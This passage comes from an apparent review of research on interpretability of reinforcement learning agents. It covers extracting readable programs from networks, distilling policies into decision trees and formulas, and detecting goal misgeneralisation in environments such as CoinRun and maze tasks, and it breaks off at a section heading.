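Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks involving lists of bits or integers, and it produced a fully correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, received example lists and had three attempts at each task. It solved 30 tasks but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. The benchmark also favours MIPS in one respect, because the researchers dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

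MIPS came close on some of the tasks it failed. In one, the lookup table had only a few wrong integers, and a person could still have seen the rule, but the search for an exact formula failed. Other networks stored continuous quantities, so MIPS had no integers or bits to find. One example is the network trained to report which number had occurred most often so far.

### Programs for parts of a transformer

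Transformers are harder to convert. *Weights to Code* (2026) attributes this to their continuous, high-dimensional activations, which do not separate into the clean tables of inputs and outputs that symbolic regression needs. It therefore trains a Discrete Transformer, designed so that its parts can be translated into Python. The method works only for networks built that way from the start.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate small transformers of a standard design into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's, such as selecting earlier positions in the text and combining what is stored there. They proved that a RASP program can reproduce the transformer exactly if a rescaling step inside the network is replaced with a linear one. However, the program needs a variable for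 every path that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with the network's depth. To shorten it, the researchers remove every part that hardly affects the output, and accept the result if it matches the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

They applied this to networks trained on formal tasks, such as copying a string or finding its most common symbol. The method often found short, readable programs for networks that also succeeded on inputs longer than those in training, but found none for networks that failed on longer inputs. If the same holds for reinforcement learning, a failed extraction may mean that an agent relies on many separate habits learned in its training environment, or just that the method was too weak.

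In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used programs to describe only the attention heads of pretrained language models. For each head, they gave another language model a summary of where the head directs its attention in sample sentences. That model wrote a Python function to predict the pattern from the text alone, then revised it once when given its best and worst predictions. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total. The program that best matched a head was usually one written for a different head, which suggests that many heads do similar things. For GPT-2, predicted and real attention overlap by only 69% on average according to the paper's main text, and 61% according to its appendix.

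The researchers then replaced heads' attention patterns with the programs' predictions, starting with the best matches. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%. With programs of the wrong type, it rose by over 1,000% after only 5–10% of the heads were replaced.

This result alone doesn't show that the programs capture what the heads do, because deleting a head can also be harmless. Hayes and colleagues repeated the test with the same heads switched off. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, programs did no better than deletion until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. On question-answering tests, the two gave nearly the same results up to about a third of the heads in TinyLlama and half in GPT-2. Many of these heads attend mostly to the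 first word and contribute little, so for the most removable heads, a successful replacement is not evidence that the program is right. In the perplexity tests on GPT-2 and Llama-3B, however, the programs beat deletion at every level of replacement. In the other comparisons, they did better than deletion once more important heads were replaced.

A program of this kind describes only which positions a head attends to. The original weights still determine what information the head passes on and what later layers do with it, so even perfect programs for every head would not make the whole model readable.

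### Obstacles in larger agents

A state machine can be the wrong format for an agent's algorithm, as it is for the Sokoban agent. Four boxes can stand on the inner 8 × 8 squares of the board in 635,376 different ways, even before counting the player's position, the walls or the plan. A machine that lists each memory separately would be useless to a reader. Taufeeque and colleagues' description is short because the same local rule applies at every square. A bottleneck that rounds activations to −1, 0 or 1 could also easily erase the small differences that determine which route the agent takes.

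MIPS could split such a memory into variables, but trying every labelling quickly becomes impossible. Four bits already give 16 clusters and about 21 trillion ways to label them. MIPS also depends on choosing its own network, the smallest it can find that does the task perfectly, while someone studying an existing agent has to work with that agent's network. That network is usually larger than necessary, makes mistakes, and learnt from rewards that do not specify a correct action for each situation.

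Researchers can now give a network's weights to a capable language model and ask what the network does, instead of building a fixed procedure. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues tried this in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) with a network that plays a simplified version of Breakout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network. Within minutes, each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The programs work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

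However, GPT-6 Astra had written this network's weights directly, without training, by designing a strategy and translating it into on-off switches. Only about 4% of the weights are nonzero, whereas a comparable network trained by reinforcement learning uses nearly all of its weights. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra reliably recovered the layout of the board from the weights but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but wrongly inferred that the agent collects moles by stepping on them. The agent has to choose the "do nothing" action to hit a mole. The comparison is not quite fair, because Astra had no tools for the trained networks. Still, the layout is the easy part, since a person can also see it in a simple plot of the first layer's weights.

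A language model can also recognise a game without understanding the policy. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four Atari policies that read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It correctly found the bytes with the largest weights, but it relied on remembered lists of what each byte means to identify Pong and Breakout. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but it had no list that fitted them, and all five attempts failed.

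## Imitating an agent's behaviour with a readable program

Researchers can imitate an agent's behaviour with a readable program without first understanding the network's internals, as they must when turning hidden states or weights into code. They run the trained agent, record what it does in many situations, and fit a program to the record. The program can be a decision tree, a formula or a few lines of code. This is a form of distillation, with the network as the teacher and the program as the student. It can capture only what the agent does, not how the network computes it.

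### Why plain copying fails

The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the student on situations from the teacher's own episodes, with the teacher's actions as the correct answers. This treats imitation as an ordinary classification task, even though an agent's mistakes, unlike a classifier's, affect its next input. Suppose the teacher always drives in the middle of the road. The student may match it almost perfectly there, but a small steering error will eventually take the student towards the edge. The training data has no examples from the edge, so the student's next action is little better than a guess and may take the car further off course.

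A 2011 method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) fixes this by letting the student choose the actions. After each attempt, the researcher records what the teacher would have done in every situation the student reached, adds these answers to the data and retrains the student on everything collected so far. The data then include the student's own errors and how to recover from them. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 students to trained networks. DAgger produced better students than behavioural cloning, both in classic control tasks and with simulated robots.

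### A program that drives a racing car

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used a similar idea to produce driving programs for the racing simulator TORCS. The teacher was a network that read 29 sensors and set the steering and acceleration.

There are far too many possible programs to search blindly, so the researchers first wrote a "sketch", a grammar that limits the program's form. It allowed if-then-else choices between PID controllers, a standard engineering tool for keeping a quantity near a target. A PID controller adds three terms, each multiplied by a constant: the current gap to the target, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change.

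The search first tunes the constants in a pool of programs to match the teacher's recorded actions, then keeps the program that earns the most reward. This program drives a lap, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken at each moment. The search then tries programs with a similar structure, picks the one whose actions are closest to the teacher's on all the data, and repeats the cycle until the reward stops improving.

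One acceleration program found this way uses only two sensors, engine speed and position across the track:

acceleration = 3.97(g − r) + 0.01 Σ(g − rᵢ) + 48.79(r′ − r).

Here r is the current engine speed, r′ is the previous one, and the sum covers the five latest readings rᵢ. The target g is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise.

Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the latest readings, two consecutive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. A reader can check this by hand, since a switch of target changes the command by about 0.16 and changes in engine speed add at most about 0.32.

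The table shows average lap times. Each search had 12 hours to find a program that could finish the race.

| Driver | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a teacher | 2:07.09 | None |
| Program fitted to the teacher's laps only | None | None |

The last row shows the drift problem again, since no program completed a lap without new answers from the teacher. The if-statements saved only 0.04 seconds on the easier track, although a reader would naturally study them first. The PID form came from the sketch, so it isn't evidence that the network contains anything like a PID controller.

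The program's steering also varied only about a quarter as much as that of the network it imitated, and the program finished four unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed. Verma and colleagues counted this as an advantage of programs. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program succeeded because it drove more slowly. They halved the reward for forward speed and trained new networks. Of the 13 networks that learnt the easier track, 10 finished one unfamiliar track and 9 finished the other. All four that learnt the harder track finished both of its test tracks. Networks can therefore generalise to unfamiliar tracks too, although more than half of the networks trained with the new reward never learnt their training track, and the program had needed no change of reward.

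### Weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger counts every mismatch between student and teacher equally, but some mistakes are harmless and others lose the game. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) measures mistakes by how much they reduce the expected reward. Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the teacher, and let V(s) be the expected reward if it follows the teacher from state s onward. Choosing action a in state s then reduces the student's expected reward by V(s) − Q(s, a).

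They illustrate the difference with a corridor. A large reward lies just below a square near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The teacher walks left and steps down into the large reward. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher on every square but one, where it walks past the reward and earns nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the teacher. The student that goes left therefore scores better if we count mismatches, but worse if we count lost reward. The student that goes right could replace the teacher with little loss of reward, but it describes the teacher's behaviour very poorly.

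Their algorithm, VIPER, fits decision trees, which reach an action through a series of threshold tests such as "is the ball's speed above 2?". Standard tree-fitting software can't use the lost reward directly, so VIPER weights each state by the worst possible loss,

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions. As a made-up example, suppose V is 10 in two Pong positions. With the ball far away, even the worst action leaves 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. With the ball about to pass the paddle, the worst action leaves 9, so the weight is 1 and the position appears ten times as often in the training data. Otherwise VIPER works like DAgger: the current tree plays, the teacher labels the positions, and the algorithm fits a new tree to a weighted sample of all the data. It finally returns the best tree from all rounds.

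In Atari Pong, VIPER matched the teacher's perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. A person can trace a single decision through a 769-node tree but can hardly understand the whole policy, and the tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes.

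### Proofs about the trees

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. They had no equations for Atari Pong, so they built a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. To prove that the tree never loses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then repeats. The game and the tree are both linear within each of a finite number of regions, so this claim can be written as a set of linear inequalities. A solver can then search for a starting position that violates the claim.

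The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this region, and the solver then proved the repaired tree correct. Each check took about five seconds or less.

Their other proofs are narrower. In a pole-balancing task, they proved that a tree with three nodes keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics. They also wanted to prove that the cart and pole always settle back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor its network had this property, so they proved it for another tree, which they fitted to a classical controller calculated from the physics. For Atari Pong, they calculated how far the inputs can change before the tree's action changes. This calculation needs no equations for the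 game, but it doesn't show whether the action is good.

### Newer ways to obtain a program

DAgger and VIPER have to query the teacher repeatedly. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) instead use a fixed set of recorded episodes that includes the teacher's value estimates for every action. They use these estimates to calculate each action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the teacher's average choice. Their student is a linear formula. Training rewards it for choosing high-advantage actions and penalises differences between its action probabilities and the teacher's.

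One test of this method used a pendulum task with 100 numbered actions, many of which apply almost the same force. Plain imitation penalises a harmless switch between two such actions. Including the advantage, which shows that they are equally good, raised the average reward and made results more consistent. In a mountain-driving task where small errors matter less, plain imitation was enough. However, the advantage shows which errors are harmful in situations the teacher met, and a student that reaches other situations still has no examples to follow.

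Dispoto and colleagues also distilled a financial trading agent. The student's formula amounted to a simple rule that buys when buy orders outweigh sell orders at the best price, and bets on a fall when sell orders outweigh buy orders. This rule was profitable without transaction costs. An analysis of the teacher, an ensemble of decision trees, had suggested that most of its many inputs mattered. The rule may be the core of the teacher's strategy, or just the part that a linear formula can express.

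The best form for a student depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues compared linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks. They rewrote every student as plain step-by-step Python, then estimated its readability from how long it took to choose an action and how much memory it used. A small network gave the best trade-off between readability and reward in Lunar Lander, and a tree did in Pong. No student solved the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers even after software picks out the objects on the screen.

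*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree plays poorly if it approximates its teacher poorly. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) avoid this problem by learning a program without a teacher. They start with a weighted mixture of if-then-else programs of different depths, which ordinary gradient-based training can adjust. A growing penalty on the spread of the weights then pushes the mixture towards a single program. An earlier method picked one program only at the end of training, which could discard useful branches. In one robot maze, its reward fell from 363 to −506 when it picked the program.

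For pole balancing, DiPRL found a program with a single test. It pushes the cart left if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω is positive, and right otherwise. Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and rotation speed. The table compares average rewards over three runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Network | VIPER tree | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|
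| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Lunar Lander | 283 | 164 | 260 |
| Mountain Car | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| Acrobot | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |

Direct learning did much better than distillation on DoorKey and Lunar Lander, but worse on Mountain Car and Acrobot. Hu and colleagues have not tested whether people understand the programs. They might not, since a person can calculate a weighted sum without seeing why the weights have those values.

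### What a copy cannot show

In the corridor whose goal never moves, the student ends up as the same program whichever of the two rules the teacher follows. DAgger doesn't help, because the goal is on the right in every state the student visits. A researcher could test the teacher in corridors with the goal on the left, but in a large game they would have to guess which of the many possible situations to test. No amount of testing can distinguish teachers that always act alike but compute their actions differently.

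Even a student that copies its teacher well is at best a hypothesis about the teacher, because it can have properties the teacher lacks. Bastani and colleagues point out that the paddle's flaw in toy Pong was in the tree and not in the network, but they could not tell whether the network had flaws of its own. The proof about the repaired tree therefore does not apply to the network. In Atari Pong, the tree received the ball's position as a number while its teacher worked from images, so the tree does not show how the network locates the ball.

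None of this matters if the program replaces the network, because once the tree controls the paddle, the proof covers the policy in use. This works for tasks where a program performs well enough, but the racing program was 45% slower than the network on the harder track, and nobody found an adequate program for Seaquest. Most of these programs also need a short list of meaningful inputs. If a second network has to produce that list from camera images, a proof about the program doesn't cover the second network's mistakes. Hu and colleagues add that a short program can still fail outside its training conditions, and that people may trust it too much because they can read it.

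### Policies written from source code

If the goal is only a working program, the network may be unnecessary. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various task environments. Codex worked out the rules, wrote a policy as an ordinary program, and revised it after trial runs. The finished program ran without the language model.

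These programs beat model-free reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks. On DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, Codex needed 1,789 steps in the environment to reach an 80% success rate. DreamerV3, a model-based method, needed 400,000, and the model-free method had not reached that rate after 10 million. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also requires computation to run the language model, which the step count leaves out. Many of the rules are easy to read. For example, one StarCraft rule makes a long-range unit retreat if an enemy close-combat unit comes within 2.8 map units.

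The source code mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Without it, Codex did worse on eight of the 16 tasks, equally well on five and better on three. Trial runs and what the language model had already learned about these public benchmarks were probably often enough. The programs were weaker at precise continuous control. On simulated walking and running tasks, where Codex had only recorded data and the source code, they averaged 59.9 points, against 80.6 for the best learning method. They were also brittle. When the agent's view in four grid tasks shrank from 7 × 7 to 5 × 5 squares, their success rate fell from 100% to at most 1%, mainly because they were written for the old input format. Codex restored it to at least 98% with one revision and no new trial runs.

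Training a network just to distil a program from it now makes little sense for a task with a good simulator and simple inputs. Extraction is still worthwhile when programs written from scratch perform too poorly, as in some robot control, or when nobody can write down the environment's rules. It may also reveal a strategy that neither people nor language models would have thought of. Extraction is useful, too, for questions about a particular network, perhaps one already in use, because a program written from scratch gives no information about that network.

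Such a program can still serve as a baseline. If it predicts the network's actions as well as an extracted program does, the extracted program may capture only what any good player must do in the task, and not how this network plays.

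## Telling the general procedure from habits of one training environment

A program or plan extracted from an agent's play may combine a procedure that would work elsewhere with habits that work only in the training environment. In the corridor with a fixed goal, "step towards the goal" and "always go right" produce the same moves, but only the first would still work if the environment changed. Researchers therefore need more than the agent's moves in training to find out which rule a network has learnt. They can change the environment, compare networks with different training, remove or transplant parts of a network, or train a network so that its parts are separate from the start, though each of these tests can give misleading results.

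### Moving the reward

The simplest test is to change something that stayed the same throughout training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The layout varied between training levels, but the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills in the new levels without pursuing the intended goal.

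Other games gave similar results. After training in mazes with a piece of cheese in the top-right corner, a simulated mouse went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learnt to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, the agent collects keys and is rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the edge of the screen.

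This test can make an agent look better than it is, because an agent that runs right will often hit a coin on the way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues controlled for chance contact with the coin by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible one.

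An agent can also fail in a new environment because it is confused, and such a failure isn't evidence about its goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seekers, each heading for a different possible goal, and under a mixture of arbitrary policies. They define goal misgeneralisation as earning little reward while taking a path that is more probable under the mixture of goal-seekers. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old square took a path about 8 million times more probable under that mixture. Another agent had memorised its route and got stuck when it started from a different square, and its path was more probable under the arbitrary policies. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

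Even a clear result rules out only some descriptions of an agent's procedure. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" both fitted the CoinRun agent's behavior until the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Its value function, however, was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and the presence of a coin had no measurable effect on it. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its value function would have expected it to stop at the wall.

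### How much variety removes a habit

Comparing networks that differ only in their training levels shows which conditions produce a habit. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. The maze habit was harder to remove. When Langosco and colleagues trained networks with the cheese in larger and larger regions around the corner, the agent still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. These comparisons are better evidence about training conditions than about any one network, because two networks can behave alike and still differ inside.

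Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few varied levels may not be enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the wrong goal there can lose a substantial part of its reward. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops within some ε of the best possible average reward. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this agent. The theorem shows that the habit can survive training, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

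The researchers propose training on regret instead, which for an agent π on a level θ is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle have zero regret everywhere, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this optimum loses at most ε on any level, however rare that level was in training. If the goal in the corridor is on the left in one episode out of 1,000, "always go right" loses only 0.001 on average, ignoring discounting, but its regret in that one episode is 1. An adversary that selects levels with high regret would show the agent mostly levels with the goal on the left until the habit disappeared.

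Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds modelled on the earlier games. When they drew training levels at random, the habit persisted until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two worlds and about 1% in the third. Methods that replay or edit high-regret levels usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. The best of them worked in all three worlds even when only 0.001% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. But it used an exact calculation of the best achievable reward, which is rarely available. With a more realistic estimate, it did worse than random levels in the game with keys and chests. The estimate relied on the highest reward so far on each level, which was often too low because the agent seldom scored well by chance on levels with few chests.

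The guarantee also covers only levels that the training system can generate, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them.

### Removing a suspected shortcut

If a network relies on a particular feature, removing that feature should change only the behaviour that depends on it. In 2020, another group of researchers tried this on a CoinRun network. They first used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to a given output. They compressed the channels of the third of five convolutional layers into a few features, then calculated how much each feature, at each position on the screen, raised or lowered the value estimate. Several features responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Attribution also helped to explain errors, such as a jump in the value estimate from 95% to 98% in one level because the network misidentified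 a yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin.

The researchers then edited the weights to make the network blind to buzzsaws. Across 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures did not increase. However, when they made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them. Similarly, if a behaviour persists after a researcher ablates a suspected shortcut, the network may still be using the shortcut through a part that the researcher has not found.

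Attribution also can't easily separate things that always occur together. The coin in CoinRun is normally next to the end wall, so a feature that seems to detect coins may partly detect the wall. When Langosco and colleagues computed attributions for their own agent's value function, the wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

### Varied levels and readable features

"Understanding RL Vision" (2020) found readable features only in networks trained on many levels. The most readable layer located objects, whose arrangement CoinRun randomises. These results led to the paper's diversity hypothesis: a network usually develops readable features for an aspect of the game if that aspect varies enough during training, and not otherwise. A network trained on only a few levels can memorise them, so it doesn't need features that apply more widely.

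To test the idea, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks with each. Two researchers then judged whether eight features in each network were interpretable, without being shown how many levels the network had trained on. The table gives averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
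| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so the training scores did not reveal these differences. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised how much time was left, and its features focused on background objects.

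The ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess from a network's value estimates how many levels it had been trained on. The researchers considered the hypothesis highly unproven.

If this hypothesis is right, agents with varied training should be both more general and easier to interpret. But varying one feature of the environment doesn't remove habits that depend on features that stay the same. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in 100,000 different mazes, and when the cheese was always near the same corner, the agents still learnt to favour that corner.

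### Redirecting a maze network

Activation patching can show more precisely than ablation what a component contributes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used it on one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. In the network's training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

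They first observed the mouse in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside this region. In each maze, the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split at a "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. A simple statistical model predicted whether it would with 82.4% accuracy, using the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. A pure route planner would ignore it, because the mouse cannot walk through walls. The cheese therefore seems to attract the mouse partly by being visually close.

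In a layer about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels out of 128 in which strong activations marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, but also something else that affects the choice.

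When the researchers set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value, the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They then removed the cheese, tried to steer the mouse to each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These averages apply to each step, so with a constant probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 3% of the time.

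Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report that redirection is also less successful in larger mazes. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

The mouse is drawn to the top right as well as to the cheese. Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese, and subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Turner constructed a similar vector for the corner from two versions of a maze, one of which extended further towards the top right. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, and it could be combined with the cheese vector, but subtracting it did not weaken the pull to the corner. The researchers did not trace this habit to particular channels.

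It is also debatable whether these edits change the mouse's goal, because the 11 channels may only record where the cheese is. A false entry would then send the mouse to the wrong place while it was still looking for cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The experiments identify an input to the part of the network that chooses a route, but they do not show how that part works. A follow-up with several targets, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found regions of strong negative activation that seem to mark places of interest and fade as the agent collects the objects there.

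### Habits from earlier training

An agent can also keep a habit from an earlier training environment. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Most of the agents were trained in two stages, usually with different target objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The preferences were fairly consistent, even though many of the objects had never appeared in training.

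Agents still valued features of their first target after the second stage, even if those features no longer earned a reward. When the two targets shared a feature, the value of that feature rose further, and the value of the second target's other feature rose less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the target's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose, for illustration, that this level is 1, all features start with a value of 0, and their values rise equally fast during training.

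| Training so far | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

After the first stage, "red" already contributes 0.5 to the value of the red ring, so the second stage adds only 0.25 to each of the ring's features. If the agent had trained only on the red ring, "ring" would have reached 0.5. The final agent values the red cross at 1.25 and the red ring at 1, so it prefers its old target to its current one.

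The full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others and to affect one another. With 57 fitted numbers shared by all the agents, it correctly identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version given only the last training stage scored 77.3%. A version without the order of the stages scored 87.1%, so the order mattered much less overall.

Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Which has more influence seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours. An agent trained on a red cross mostly preferred crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mostly preferred red objects. All the agents used the same type of network in the same kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each only once.

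### Training a network in separate parts

Researchers can encourage separate parts to form in a network instead of searching for them in an ordinary one. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* does this by assigning each neuron a position on a plane and penalising strong connections, especially between distant neurons. During training, neurons also swap places within their layers to reduce the penalty. An algorithm then looks for modules, which are groups of neurons that have similar patterns of activity and few connections to the rest of the network.

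In small grid worlds where the agent avoids moving balls or walks to a key, the modules seemed to control movement along different axes. With the left-right module disabled, the agent rarely moved left or right but still avoided the balls by moving up and down. This is good evidence that the modules work independently.

But independent modules do not necessarily separate a general procedure from a habit. A left-right module could contain "always go right" just as easily as "step towards the goal". The penalty also changes what the network learns, so a network trained with it is poor evidence of how ordinary networks are organised. In Pong, the method produced only one module, though this result is preliminary and comes from a single training run.

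### Whether a clean split is possible

Ablation and activation patching work best if the general procedure and the habit occupy different parts of the network, but sometimes the same weights encode both. Taufeeque and colleagues had to strengthen the Sokoban agent's route-building kernels to make them work on much larger boards, so the weights that encoded a general rule also limited it to short routes. In Brown and Young's model, the value of "red" accumulates over both training stages, with no separate component for either. The maze network's cheese channels also carry other information that affects the mouse's choice.

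Whether a procedure is general also depends on the environments considered. "Always go right" is a general solution for corridors of any length with the goal at the right end. Similarly, features that help a language model format its answers are scaffolding only if the model will be used with other formats. Listing the changes under which a component kept working is more precise than calling it general.

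### Recovering the environment's rules from a policy

A transition model is neither a general procedure nor a mere habit. It applies only to one environment, but an agent can use it to pursue many different goals there. *General agents contain world models* proves that sufficiently flexible agents must have learnt such a model. The theorem covers agents that receive a goal as input and can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. The agent must see the full state of its environment, which must have a finite number of states, each reachable from all the others. Suppose the agent achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

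√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if n = 50 and 0.03 if n = 500.

The proof extracts these probabilities by making the agent choose between two goals. For example, suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent has to push it ten times and get either at most k openings or more than k, and its first move indicates which it will attempt. A capable agent chooses "more than k" if k is 6 or less and "at most k" if k is 7 or more. The value of k at which it switches implies a probability close to 0.7.

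The researchers tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model was still low. This error fell as agents learnt to pursue longer sequences of goals.

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only goals for the next step, whose policies need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if they are optimal. It also does not apply to the CoinRun and maze agents, which do not take goals as input and can do well in training by habit alone. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that the policy contains information about the transition probabilities, but not that the agent uses a transition model to plan. The probabilities recovered from the policy may also have large relative errors for rare transitions.

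### Recovering the rules from action values

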